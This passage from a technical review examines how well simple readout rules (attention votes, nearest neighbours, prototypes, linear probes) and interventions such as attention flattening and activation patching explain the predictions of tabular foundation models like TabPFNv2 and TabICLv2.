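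A more serious problem is that the attention vote misses the three-point accuracy limit on TabPFNv2, the model for which Biloš and colleagues call it faithful. On average, the vote is right on 80.4 percent of rows and TabPFNv2 on 85.4 percent, a gap of 5.0 points. The gap for Mitra is smaller, at 4.5 points, yet they conclude that the vote does not fully meet their standard there because the gap exceeds three points. In their summary table, the vote passes for TabPFNv2 because they consider tables with few or a moderate number of classes separately, where they put the gap at about two points. They do not split Mitra's results in this way.

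The average gap and the pass counts are consistent if a few tables account for most of the shortfall. The 43 datasets that pass the loosest thresholds can contribute only a little to the average gap of 5.0 points, so the vote would have to trail TabPFNv2 by more than 30 points on average across the other six. It would then match the model closely on most tables and very poorly on a few. A potential user would want to know which tables those are, but neither figure identifies them.

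TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 give the same answer on 93.4 percent of rows. TabPFNv2's attention vote agrees with TabICLv2 almost as often as with TabPFNv2 itself, on 86.2 percent of rows compared with 87.4 percent. The nearest prototype agrees with TabICLv2 on 92.2 percent, slightly less often than TabPFNv2 does. Much of the agreement must therefore reflect what any good classifier would predict from these tables. Accuracy alone is somewhat less likely to produce a high correlation with the model's probabilities, but Biloš and colleagues don't report that correlation across models.

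### Every rule on every model

If the rules describe something particular to each model, a rule that fits one model should do worse on the others. Biloš and colleagues tested this by applying four rules to all three models. They call this transplantation, although each rule uses the tested model's own vectors or attention weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the difference from the model's own accuracy in brackets.

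| Model | Its own output | Attention vote | Neighbour vote | Prototypes | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4 | 80.4 (−5.0) | 54.7 (−30.7) | 52.3 (−33.1) | 61.7 (−23.7) |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4 | 47.0 (−39.5) | 85.6 (−0.8) | 85.4 (−1.1) | 85.9 (−0.5) |
| Mitra | 86.0 | 81.5 (−4.5) | 78.9 (−7.0) | 76.9 (−9.0) | 77.6 (−8.3) |

Prototypes are nearly as good as TabICLv2's own head, but hardly better than a constant guess on TabPFNv2. The attention vote works well on TabPFNv2 but poorly on TabICLv2. This is good evidence that the two models arrange class information differently, even though they mostly give the same answers.

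The size of the contrast depends partly on the layers chosen. The vector-based readouts of TabPFNv2 use its last layer, where a linear readout gets 61.7 percent, compared with 79.8 percent at layer 10. For the attention vote on TabICLv2, Biloš and colleagues used the layer with the sharpest attention on each dataset. When they chose the most accurate layer instead, the vote rose from 47.0 to 60.1 percent. That is still 26 points below the model's own accuracy, so the vote works poorly on TabICLv2 at any layer.

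On some tables, the vote on TabICLv2 does much worse than guessing. On one set of handwritten digits with ten classes, it is right on 4.3 percent of rows, where random guesses would get 10 percent. On a synthetic table with four classes, it gets 8.0 percent instead of 25. For the vote to score this low, queries must systematically give less weight to rows of their own class. In a separate measurement that allowed for how close the rows are to each other, queries gave significantly less attention to rows of their own class on 43 of the 49 datasets, and extra attention on none. Attention weights in TabICLv2 evidently do not work like votes for a label.

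Mitra is weaker evidence that each model needs its own rule. The attention vote comes closest to the model, but a neighbour vote is only 2.6 points behind. The Mitra results come from a single random split per dataset, so a difference this small should not carry much weight.

These results all come from fairly small tables. To test the effect of size, Biloš and colleagues took the six OpenML datasets with the most suitable numbers of rows and compared contexts of about 1,000 and 1,500 rows. TabPFNv2's attention vote agreed with the model on 83.7 percent of queries with the shorter context and 86.0 percent with the longer one. For TabICLv2's prototypes, the figures were 92.3 and 92.4 percent. The longer context made no clear difference, but TabPFNv2's developers designed it for tables of up to 10,000 rows, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026).

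### Predicting numbers instead of classes

The same models can also predict numbers, such as the price of a used car. Class averages have no direct counterpart here, but a neighbour vote can be replaced by the average value of the nearest rows, and an attention vote by a weighted average of all the known values. Biloš and colleagues tried such rules on ten datasets and measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

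For TabPFNv2, the attention-weighted average at layer 9 again follows the model's predictions closely, with a mean correlation of 0.89 on nine of the ten datasets. On the tenth, a dataset on forest fires, the correlation is −0.58, but the model does no better there than always predicting the mean, so there is little for the weighted average to match.

No simple rule reproduces the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers, which has an average $R^2$ of 0.81. A linear readout of its last layer has an $R^2$ of −0.47, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The best attention-weighted average at any layer has a correlation of 0.73 with the model's predictions. Averaging the ten nearest rows in the last layer comes closest, with a correlation of 0.87, but its $R^2$ is 0.57. The nearest rows show roughly whether a value will be high or low. The model's head, a small network that outputs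 999 quantiles, extracts considerably more from the same vector.

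## If a readout fails, is the class information missing?

The class information is usually still present when a readout fails. The failure shows only that one rule, applied to certain vectors with certain labelled examples, did not separate the classes. The model's final output is often proof that the information was there, because the model computes everything after a given layer from that layer's vectors. If the final output is right for 85 percent of rows, each layer must hold enough information to get 85 percent right.

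This argument applies only to all of a layer's vectors taken together, but a readout usually uses one vector per input. When the input is a table, a query row's vector can reflect the labels only after attention has brought them in from the context rows. A low score at an early layer may therefore mean that this vector does not yet contain the class. At the last layer, the argument does apply to the single vector, because the head computes its answer from that vector alone.

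In the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers, a linear readout of the last-layer vector fails even though the model's head predicts well from the same vector. The vector therefore contains the information, but a weighted sum cannot extract it. Biloš and colleagues found that no linear readout of an earlier layer exceeds an $R^2$ of 0.07 either.

The results for TabPFNv2 are harder to explain. On 42 datasets, a new linear readout of its last layer classified 58.2 percent of rows correctly, and a small neural network with one hidden layer classified 59.8 percent correctly. The model's own head, which also has one hidden layer, gets about 85 percent. Since adding a hidden layer to the readout helped so little, the problem evidently lies in the vectors or the labelled examples, not in the readout's flexibility. On TabICLv2, the same two readouts came within one percentage point of the model's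 own accuracy.

### The distance measure

The result of a nearest-neighbour readout depends on how nearness is defined. The table shows how often various votes agree with TabPFNv2's final output on the 49 datasets of Biloš and colleagues. Every vote except the last is taken among the five nearest context rows.

| Vectors | Distance or rule | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw columns | Euclidean | 81.3 |
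| Layer 9 | Euclidean | 56.1 |
| Layer 9 | Cosine | 56.2 |
| Layer 9 | Mahalanobis | 41.4 |
| Layer 9 | Mahalanobis with shrinkage | 71.7 |
| Layer 9 | Learned | 74.2 |
| Layer 9 | Euclidean, all rows vote with a fitted temperature | 83.7 |

Euclidean and cosine distance give almost the same result, but this is a weaker check than it looks. According to the component list in Rezaei Balef and colleagues, TabPFNv2 normalises its vectors in every layer without learned scaling. All token vectors therefore have the same length, so the two distances must rank neighbours identically.

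Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the data vary in each direction:

$$d(h, g) = \sqrt{(h-g)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-g)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the stored representations. If the directions are uncorrelated, the formula divides the difference along each direction by that direction's standard deviation. A difference of 0.1 along a direction with standard deviation 0.1 then counts as much as a difference of 10 along a direction with standard deviation 10.

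This keeps any one direction from dominating the others, but the variances have to be estimated from the context rows, and there are often too few of them. A TabPFNv2 token has 192 numbers, while the 120 context rows of the iris dataset can vary in at most 119 directions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse without some correction. With a few hundred rows, $\Sigma$ has an inverse, but the smallest estimated variances are much too small, and dividing by them magnifies noise.

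The usual correction, shrinkage, blends the estimated covariance with a simpler one that has no tiny variances. Here it raised agreement from 41.4 to 71.7 percent. A neighbour vote on TabICLv2's last layer is known to work, but switching it from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance lowered agreement from 93.8 to 71.4 percent. Biloš and colleagues attribute the drop to the small contexts. A researcher who had tried only Mahalanobis distance would have badly underestimated how well TabICLv2 separates the classes.

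The learned distance comes from neighbourhood components analysis, which uses labels to find a linear transformation after which near neighbours tend to share a class. Its 74.2 percent is therefore partly due to training. This objection hardly applies to the last rule in the table, which uses plain Euclidean distances and has every context row vote with a weight that falls with distance. The only fitted quantity is the temperature, a single number that could not create class structure missing from the distances.

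It is unclear how much the soft vote improves on the ordinary one, because Biloš and colleagues report two very different accuracies for what appears to be the same readout. The five-neighbour Euclidean vote at layer 9 has an accuracy of 56.1 percent in the comparison used for the table above, but 77.4 percent in a later table. The first figure averages ten random splits of each dataset and the second averages five, which cannot explain a gap of 21 points. The higher figure is more consistent with the linear readout's accuracy of 78.0 percent at that layer. The lower one is almost identical to the figure for the last layer, so somebody may have mixed up the layers. If 77.4 percent is correct, the vote at layer 9 is mediocre and still slightly worse than a vote on the raw columns, and the difference between distances is much smaller than the table above suggests.

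### Dominant directions and hubs

In TabPFNv2, a few directions account for most of the variation between rows. Write $p_i$ for the share of the total variance along direction $i$. The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The participation ratio equals the number of directions if all have the same variance, and falls towards 1 as the variance concentrates in one direction. At layer 9 it averages 2.8, although the vectors have 192 dimensions. For a table with a ratio of exactly 2.8, the squared shares of variance add up to 1/2.8, or about 0.36, so the largest single share must lie between 36 and 60 percent.

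Euclidean distance between two feature vectors depends mostly on the few strongest directions, so the nearest-neighbour vote works only if the classes differ along them. In the image model MAE, these directions carried little class information and degraded the neighbour vote on patches. Rescaling the directions could help for such a model.

The weakest directions can also make distances less reliable. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that distances in tabular models were noisy, and that classes separated more clearly after they used principal component analysis to keep only the strongest directions, up to 95 percent of the variance. Mahalanobis distance magnifies the discarded directions. No distance is a safe default for every model, because a correction that would suit MAE can make the readout worse in a tabular model.

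Hubs, such as the plain pictures that were close to nearly everything in ResNet152, are another possible cause. A hub can easily sway a vote among five rows but has less influence when all rows vote, so hubs might explain part of the soft vote's advantage. The evidence in tabular transformers is only indirect. Biloš and colleagues attack the models by flipping the labels of the context rows that are most often neighbours, but the damage from this attack does not measure how much hubs distort an ordinary neighbour vote.

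### When the coordinates change

A trained readout also depends on the coordinates in which it learned. Suppose a change to the model rotates every representation $h$ into $Rh$. The distances between inputs stay the same, but a linear readout with the old weights $w$ may now fail completely. Rotating the weights as well repairs it, because

$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$$

After the model changes, a readout that keeps its old weights can no longer identify the classes, but one with newly trained weights works as well as before. Neighbour and prototype readouts need no retraining, as long as the stored examples also pass through the changed model.

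Biloš and colleagues used this contrast to test the effect of removing parts of TabICLv2. Before its 12 main layers, the model processes the input table's columns in three blocks, the third of which compresses the features into one vector per row. They removed one block at a time and applied linear readouts to the vectors entering the main layers. In the results table, "frozen" readouts were trained on the intact model, and "retrained" readouts were fitted again after the removal. All figures are accuracies in percent.

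| Column block removed | Frozen readout | Retrained readout | Model's final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| First | 58.3 | 78.7 | 83.6 |
| Second | 65.5 | 80.6 | 84.9 |
| Third | 55.5 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

Without the third block, the frozen readout loses nearly 26 points but the retrained one loses only 6, so most of the class information has survived in different coordinates. Biloš and colleagues conclude that the main layers can't use information in these coordinates, which would explain why the model's own accuracy collapses too.

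Removing the first block hurts the frozen readout almost as much, yet the model loses less than three points. The main layers can evidently still work after a change that makes a fixed set of weights fail, perhaps because they compare query rows with context rows that have changed in the same way. So a frozen readout's failure is not reliable evidence that the rest of the model can no longer use a representation.

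At the last layer, removing the third column block leaves the frozen readout with 70.4 percent accuracy on the query rows and the retrained one with only 60.2 percent. The frozen readout is linear, so linear boundaries that reach 70.4 percent still exist. This counts against Biloš and colleagues' interpretation that the classes are no longer linearly organised there. Retraining on the context rows could have kept the old weights, so it must have found others that fitted those rows better but carried over less well to the query rows.

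The evidence from TabPFNv2 is mixed. When Biloš and colleagues switched off the feed-forward network in layer 9, a frozen readout at that layer fell from 78.0 to 45.1 percent on the 49 datasets. A retrained readout lost only 6.3 points on a smaller set of 11, which suggests that the class information was still there but in different coordinates. Switching off the feed-forward network in layer 0 lowered the frozen readout to 40.4 percent. They interpret this as a change of coordinates too, but retraining hardly helped here, as the retrained readout still fell from 90.7 to 42.6 percent on the 11 datasets. The experiment therefore does not show that the class information survives without layer 0's feed-forward network.

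### Reading early layers with the model's own head

Coordinates also change from layer to layer in an intact model. This matters for the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It feeds the vector from an intermediate layer straight into the model's own head, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Like the class vectors of Vilas and colleagues, it needs no labelled examples but can miss an answer that the layer holds in a form the head does not expect. Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can make it unreliable. Their tuned lens first translates the vector with a matrix $A_l$ and a shift $b_l$, which they train separately for each layer $l$:

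$$\text{logit lens: } \text{head}(h^{(l)}) \qquad\qquad \text{tuned lens: } \text{head}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)$$

Rezaei Balef and colleagues adapted the idea to six tabular models, including TabPFNv2 and the first version of TabICL. For each layer, they took a copy of the model's head and trained it further on synthetic tables for about 100,000 steps, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Every weight in the head can change, so this readout is more flexible than the tuned lens.

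In another respect it is a stricter test than an ordinary linear readout, because the researchers do not refit the head for each table. The head can work on a new table only if the layer represents the classes in much the same way for all tables.

These retrained heads made the good early predictions mentioned above, on 49 two-class tasks. The original head, applied to the same vectors, needed more layers to predict well. In TabPFNv2 and its successor TabPFN-2.5, it was still improving at depths where the retrained heads had levelled off. So one thing the later layers do in these models is convert an answer that is already present into the form the original head requires.

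The choice of metric affects this comparison. Rezaei Balef and colleagues use ROC-AUC as their main metric, which is the chance that a randomly chosen row of one class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen row of the other. Suppose a model assigns illness probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.43 to three ill patients and 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 to three healthy ones. Every ill patient ranks above every healthy one, so ROC-AUC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the model classifies all six as healthy and its accuracy is 50%.

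In the tabular models, the original head matched the retrained heads on ROC-AUC from the middle layers onwards, but remained well behind on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. The head ranked the rows properly but its decision threshold was in the wrong place. Scoring such a readout by accuracy alone would make it look as if it had found much less class information than it had.

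### Which rows supply the labelled examples?

Biloš and colleagues found that linear readouts of TabPFNv2 do badly until performance jumps at layer 9, whereas Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that good predictions are available early. The most likely reason for this apparent disagreement is that the two studies trained their readouts on different kinds of rows.

In *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*, Ye, Liu and Chao (2025) explain why a readout trained on context rows may fail on query rows. TabPFNv2 has a cell for each row's label, which holds the true label in a context row and a placeholder, such as the average of the known labels, in a query row. The readout may therefore learn to look up the label that the model was given, which doesn't help with a query row.

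The low scores of Biloš and colleagues point the same way. Before the jump, all layers but layer 4 fall below the 50 percent that a readout without any class information could get by always picking the most common class. Overfitting could explain some of the shortfall, because a readout that has memorised noise will guess. But if its guesses follow the class proportions $p_c$, it is right with probability

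$$\sum_c p_c^2 \;\geq\; \frac{1}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Given the class counts of the 49 datasets, $1/C$ averages about 35 percent. The readouts at layers 0, 1 and 2 get 30.7, 32.0 and 28.7 percent, so even guessing would have served them slightly better. A systematic difference between the training and test vectors could produce such scores. If all query rows are displaced in the same direction, the readout may assign nearly all of them to one class, and that class may be rare.

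This explanation is an inference, and it depends on how Biloš and colleagues split the rows, which they describe in two ways. In the main text, the readout learns from context rows and predicts query rows. The methods appendix instead describes an 80/20 split of the context rows alone. Under that split, the training and test rows would both carry their labels, so there would be no mismatch. But each test vector could then contain the answer, which would make the low scores very odd, so the main text's description fits the results better.

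So does a detail in their measurements of how far the vectors spread. At the input to TabPFNv2, the effective rank is zero, which means that the measured vectors are identical for all rows. The label cells of query rows would look like this, since they all hold the same placeholder. A readout has to give identical vectors the same class. Had it also learned from identical vectors, it would have picked the most common class and been right on about 50 percent of rows, but it got 39.4. It apparently learned from vectors that did vary, as the label cells of context rows do. (The zero might also just stand for a value that nobody computed.)

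A readout may also fail because it leaves out the cells that hold the class information. Biloš and colleagues read out Mitra's layers by averaging the feature cells of each row, without the label slot. If Mitra's later layers move the class information into that slot, that could explain why the readouts get worse towards the last layers while the model's output does not. For TabPFNv2, they say only that the linear readout takes a layer's activations and don't specify which cells it uses.

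### Extracting context rows as if they were queries

One of two ways to avoid the mismatch is to train the readout on query rows. Rezaei Balef and colleagues gave the model half of the labelled rows as query rows instead of context, trained linear readouts on them, and tested the readouts on other query rows. This halves the context, so the model may predict less well.

With this set-up, a readout trained at an earlier layer and applied to a later one generally worked better than the reverse. They conclude that each layer keeps most of what earlier layers have written and adds to it. They also measured how much farther apart rows of different classes were, on average, than rows of the same class. This gap grew with depth in all six models. In TabPFNv2 it jumped noticeably at layer 5, several layers before the jump in the linear readout of Biloš and colleagues.

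Ye and colleagues keep more of the context. They split the labelled rows into, for example, ten parts and run the model ten times, each time using one part as query rows with placeholder labels and the other nine as context. Every labelled row gets a vector that the model computed without that row's label. *TabFORGE* (2026), which presents a model for generating synthetic tables, uses the same procedure to obtain vectors for its training rows.

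Ye and colleagues then trained logistic regression on the resulting vectors and ranked six methods by accuracy on each of 29 datasets. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Part by part, up to three layers combined | 2.24 |
| Part by part, layer 12 | 2.45 |
| TabPFNv2's own output | 3.12 |
| Ordinary context-row vectors | 3.43 |
| Part by part, layer 9 | 4.72 |
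| Part by part, layer 6 | 5.03 |

A linear readout of the last layer thus ranked ahead of the model once the readout's training rows had gone through the model as queries. In Biloš and colleagues' experiments, a linear readout of the same layer trailed the model by more than 20 points. The first result is good evidence that TabPFNv2's last layer separates the classes.

In the fourth row of the table, however, a readout trained on ordinary context-row vectors ranked only slightly behind the model. Ranks don't show the size of a gap, but a method that usually trailed by 20 points would have come last or nearly last on most datasets. So the mismatch can't fully explain why the last layer looks so poor in one study and so good in the other. The choice of cells, the datasets or the data preparation may also contribute.

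The results for the middle layers are less conclusive than they seem. Ye and colleagues call the last layer 12, so their layer 9 is layer 8 in the numbering of Biloš and colleagues, just before the 31-point jump at layer 9. Even with comparable vectors, linear readouts at that layer ranked well below the model. There may therefore be a real improvement in the last few layers, though probably a smaller one than 31 points.

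### An experiment that could settle the conflict

The two main studies of TabPFNv2's layers differ in too many ways to compare directly. One measures accuracy on tables with up to ten classes, while the other measures ROC-AUC, mainly on two-class tables. They share some datasets, including one on diabetes and one on gym members, which would be a convenient place to start comparing them.

A decisive experiment would train two linear readouts at every layer of TabPFNv2, one on ordinary context-row vectors and the other on vectors extracted part by part. Both would use the same cell, labelled rows and penalty on large weights, and predict the same query rows. The experiment would report accuracy as well as ROC-AUC, and repeat the comparison with neighbour votes and prototypes.

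If the second readout did well from an early layer, the jump at layer 9 would mostly reflect context and query vectors becoming comparable there. If both readouts failed at the early layers while the retrained heads of Rezaei Balef and colleagues succeeded on the same rows, those layers would contain class information in a form that a linear rule can't use, or can't learn from a single table. If accuracy stayed low while ROC-AUC was high, the main fault would be a misplaced decision boundary.

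Two more checks would take little effort. One is to count how often each readout assigns every query row of a table to the same class, as it would if all the query vectors were shifted together. The other is to train a classifier at each layer to tell context rows from query rows. If its accuracy were almost perfect up to layer 8 and much lower from layer 9 onwards, this would be direct evidence that the mismatch causes the jump.

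## If a readout agrees, does the model compute its answer that way?

A model can give the same answers as a simple rule while using a very different procedure. To find out which procedure a model uses, a researcher has to change something inside the model or its input and check whether the output changes as the rule predicts. Interventions on tabular models have shown that TabPFNv2 needs selective attention in layer 9, but they have not shown that TabICLv2 compares rows with class averages. TabICLv2 can't be following the prototype rule exactly as published, because the averages in the rule never reach the model's head.

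### Different rules, same answers

At TabICLv2's last layer, prototypes, a neighbour vote and a linear readout all come within about one percentage point of the model's own accuracy. Biloš and colleagues found that any two of the prototype readout, the neighbour vote and the model's own head agree on about 92 to 94 percent of rows. This agreement does not prove that the model uses either rule, because both rules match its answers about equally well.

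A readout can agree with a model that computes its answer differently. Suppose a model computes one score for each patient and predicts "ill" if the score is above zero, without comparing rows or computing averages. Three healthy context rows have scores of −3, −2 and −1, and three ill ones have scores of 1, 2 and 3. A new patient scores 0.4, so the model predicts "ill". The three nearest context rows have scores of 1, −1 and 2, so a vote also gives "ill". The class averages are −2 and 2, and 0.4 is closer to 2, so a prototype readout gives the same answer. A linear readout would put its threshold near zero and agree as well.

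A readout is especially likely to agree with the model at the last layer, because the head is a small network that computes the answer from the query row's final vector. Vectors that lead to different answers must therefore differ in a way that a small network can use. Distances may still fail to capture that difference; for example, neighbour votes and prototypes both fail at the last layer of TabPFNv2. Their success on TabICLv2 shows something about how its representations are arranged, but not how the model produced that arrangement.

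Much of the agreement is also present before the model does any computation. The table shows how often (in percent) a vote among the nearest context rows matches TabICLv2's answer.

| Neighbours | Vote on the raw columns | Vote on the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8 | 93.3 |
| 3 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 93.8 |
| 10 | 82.8 | 94.1 |

A ten-neighbour readout disagrees with TabICLv2 about two-thirds less often when it uses the last layer instead of the raw columns. The resulting 94 percent agreement is not distinctive, because TabPFNv2 agrees with TabICLv2 nearly as often, even though the two models' layers represent the classes quite differently.

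### Do the class averages reach the head?

TabICLv2's head computes the class scores from the query row's final vector alone. The prototype rule averages the context rows' final vectors, and the neighbour vote searches them, but no later step in the model uses them. Deleting them after the last layer would disable both readouts without changing the model's prediction.

The model could still do something similar to either rule earlier, by comparing rows or collecting class averages in its 12 main layers. In each of these, attention lets the query row draw on the context rows' vectors from the layer before. To test for comparisons, Biloš and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the attention from one row to another and the distance between them. A rank correlation is 0 when two orderings are unrelated. They measured distance in the raw columns, in the representations and between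 the label vectors, and the correlation was below 0.08 in every layer. As described earlier, attention from queries was also no higher to rows of their own class, once the researchers had allowed for distance.

The nearest rows at the last layer predict TabICLv2's answer for about 94 percent of queries, but the model doesn't preferentially attend to them. Rows of the same class probably end up close together because the model has processed them in similar ways. Closeness would then be a result of the computation, not how the model classifies.

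In TabPFNv2, by contrast, attention at layer 9 goes more to rows with similar raw columns on 45 of the 49 datasets, with a median rank correlation of 0.32. A comparison between rows is therefore much more plausible in this model.

The low correlations in TabICLv2 are evidence against a search for the nearest rows by ordinary distance, but they don't rule out every kind of comparison. Attention compares learned projections of two vectors, so two rows can match in the few directions that affect the comparison while lying far apart overall. The correlations also provide little evidence about class averages, which a model could compute without a search.

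### A model that votes by design

The last step of TabPFN-3 needs no surrogate rule, because its developers built an attention vote into the head. According to *TabPFN-3*, the head multiplies the final vectors by learned matrices to get a vector $q$ for the query row and a vector $k_n$ for each context row $n$. The attention weights are

$$\alpha_n^{(j)} = \frac{e^{\,q^{(j)} \cdot k_n^{(j)}/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q^{(j)} \cdot k_m^{(j)}/\sqrt{D}}}$$

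Here $j$ runs over the attention heads and $D$ is the number of dimensions per head. The model then uses these weights in an attention vote, averaged over the heads. The developers call this soft nearest-neighbour retrieval. In this model, unlike in TabICLv2, the context rows' final vectors affect the answer.

The last step of TabPFN-3 is known, so we can use the model to see how misleading a good match can be. Gong and colleagues fitted a linear readout to its last layer, and the readout was right on 85.6 percent of rows across 72 datasets, compared with 87.4 percent for the model. This 1.8-point gap is well within the three points that Biloš and colleagues allow a surrogate rule. A researcher who did not know the architecture might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the head is a linear classifier.

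However, the vote explains only the last step. When Gong and colleagues applied the same head to the vectors after the third layer, it was right on 80.4 percent of rows. The rule is identical at both depths, so the extra seven points come from the layers in between, which change which context rows a query resembles. Gong and colleagues measured how the shape of the representations changes across layers, but nobody has yet explained how the layers do this.

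### What flattened attention shows

An intervention can decide between two rules only if they predict different outcomes. When Biloš and colleagues removed the labels from TabICLv2's context rows, accuracy fell by 44 points, and shuffling the labels reduced it to chance. But prototypes, neighbour votes and linear readouts all need correct labels, so all three predict both drops.

The conclusion also depends on whether the intervention tests necessity or sufficiency. A part is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model still works when only that part does its normal job. A part can be necessary without computing the answer, just as a computer needs its power cable to add numbers but the cable doesn't add them.

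Biloš and colleagues' most direct test replaces a layer's attention weights with an equal weight of $1/N$ for each of the $N$ context rows, so every query receives the same average of the context. The table shows the resulting losses and the loss from switching off a feed-forward network in TabPFNv2. The TabPFNv2 figures come from ten datasets and the TabICLv2 figures from 49.

| Model | Intervention | Loss of accuracy (points) |
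|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Equal attention in layer 9 | 38.6 |
| TabPFNv2 | One layer's feed-forward network off | 46.0 |
| TabICLv2 | Equal attention in layer 0 | 2.3 |
| TabICLv2 | Equal attention in layer 11 | 0.2 |
| TabICLv2 | Equal attention in the first six layers | 7.3 |
| TabICLv2 | Equal attention in the last six layers | 12.5 |
| TabICLv2 | Equal attention in all 12 layers | 29.0 |

In TabPFNv2, accuracy fell from 87.4 to 48.8 percent, about the accuracy expected from the attention vote. With equal weights, each class's share of the vote equals its share of the context rows, so the vote always picks the most common class. Always guessing that class is right on about 50 percent of rows across all 49 datasets, though the figure may differ for the ten used here.

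This is the best causal evidence for any of the surrogate rules, but it is not very specific. Switching off the feed-forward network in any single layer did even more damage. Biloš and colleagues therefore call the attention at layer 9 necessary but not sufficient. Attention also passes on vectors, not just labels, so the model may get more information from the context rows than their label votes.

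The version of TabPFNv2 that predicts numbers fits the rule less well. If the model averaged the known values by attention weight, equal weights would give every query the same prediction, and $R^2$ would be about zero. With equal weights at layer 9, $R^2$ fell only from 0.79 to 0.59. Biloš and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to attention in this version already being fairly even. That may be true, but it doesn't reconcile the result with the rule, because the model evidently gets most of its accuracy without depending on selective attention at layer 9.

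In TabICLv2, no single layer's attention is necessary, but the model does badly when all 12 layers lose theirs. A part can contribute to an answer without being necessary if other parts can make up for its loss. The heads in TabPFNv2's layer 9 behave similarly. Switching off the most important of the six heads lowers performance by 3.9 points on average, compared with nearly 39 for flattening the attention of all six.

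None of this tests whether TabICLv2 uses class averages, because a model can compute those with equal attention. Suppose each context row passes on its features $x_i$ in a slot reserved for its class. An equal average over all the rows then gives, in the slot for class $c$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]\, x_i = \frac{n_c}{N}\,\mu_c$$

This is the class average multiplied by the class's share of the rows. We don't know whether TabICLv2 does anything like this. A model that did could tolerate equal attention in one layer, but so could a model that never computes an average, because its 11 other layers could compensate.

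### Damage from unnatural interventions

An intervention can also lower a model's performance by giving later layers vectors unlike any that occurred in training. The drop is then weak evidence about what the altered part normally does.

In TabICLv2, a linear readout of the vectors that enter the 12 main layers is right on 81.2 percent of rows. Making attention equal in all 12 layers lowers the model's own accuracy by 29 points, to 57.2 percent. If this only removed the benefit of selective attention, the class information already in the entering vectors should still have supported a much better answer. Part of the loss therefore probably occurs because later layers and the head cannot handle the altered vectors.

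Mitra is a more extreme case. Biloš and colleagues switched off its attention between rows on a dataset about balance scales, where the classes are "left", "right" and "balanced". Accuracy fell from 95.4 to 8.0 percent, although always guessing the most common class would give about 46 percent. Roughly 8 percent of the rows are "balanced", so the damaged model probably gave "balanced" as its answer for every row. Biloš and colleagues treat the collapse as evidence that attention between rows is essential to Mitra. It is, but only because labels have no other way to reach a query row, so the test would have come out the same if Mitra used prototypes.

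The result can depend on the choice of replacement. TabPFNv2's column encoding includes a constant vector of 192 learned numbers. Setting this vector to zero lowered accuracy from 85.4 to 33.8 percent, but replacing each number with its sign, +1 or −1, left accuracy at 85.5 percent. In both tests, the researchers had also switched off the rest of the encoding, which made no difference by itself. Someone who tried only zeros would probably have concluded that the model needs the exact learned values, when it only needs something in that position.

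A gentler test of the attention vote would replace a query's layer-9 attention weights with those of another query from the same table. The model produces such weights normally. If it computes its answer by this vote, the answer should change to the class that the borrowed weights favour. A change to that class would be much better evidence than a collapse, which many kinds of damage can cause.

### Why patching restored everything

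Activation patching works in the opposite direction, by repairing a damaged run. The researcher runs the model normally and stores its vectors, then runs it again with something corrupted, such as shuffled labels. During the second run, the researcher replaces the vectors at one site with the stored ones and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{normal} - \text{corrupted}}$$

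On ten datasets, shuffling the labels lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy from 87.4 to 49.7 percent. Patching layer 0, 5 or 9 restored all of the lost accuracy. Patching layer 0, 6 or 11 of TabICLv2 had the same effect.

The method guarantees a recovery of 1 at each of these layers, so the result doesn't show that any of them plays a special role in producing the answer. Biloš and colleagues replaced a layer's whole state, and everything the model computes afterwards depends only on that state, so the repaired run is identical to the normal one from that point on. Even a layer that did nothing would have a recovery of 1.

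The one exception was the last column-processing block of TabICLv2. Patching it raised accuracy only from 50.2 to 53.8 percent, far below the normal 89.1 percent. Biloš and colleagues connect this with the block's role as a bottleneck that compresses each row into one vector. A simpler explanation is that labels enter the model again at the start of the 12 main layers, so the shuffled labels corrupt the run a second time after the patch.

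Patching is more informative when it replaces only a small part of the model's activations, such as one token's vector or one head's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) patched individual tokens in vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, a readout could accurately recover the count from the tokens that show the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching these tokens changed the prediction even though readouts recovered little about the count. Similarly, the context rows after TabICLv2's last layer hold plenty of class information that the model no longer uses.

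Even precise patching is not enough to determine whether a token that changes the prediction carries the count itself or only some intermediate signal.

### Attacks on the context rows

If a surrogate rule is right, it should also predict which changes to a table make the model's predictions worse. Biloš and colleagues designed several changes to test this and tried them on 24 datasets. Hub poisoning flips the labels of the most central 15 percent of context rows, which should distort a vote among neighbours. Rank warp replaces each value with its rank in the column, so that 1, 2 and 100 become 1, 2 and 3, which should disrupt a rule based on distances.

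They compared the models with XGBoost, which fits gradient-boosted trees, and a small neural network, both trained from scratch on the altered tables. The results table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. It also includes a cube-root transformation, which preserves the order of the values and changes their spacing smoothly.

| Change | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra (second version) | XGBoost | Neural network |
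|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub poisoning | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Rank warp | 8.0 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Cube root | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

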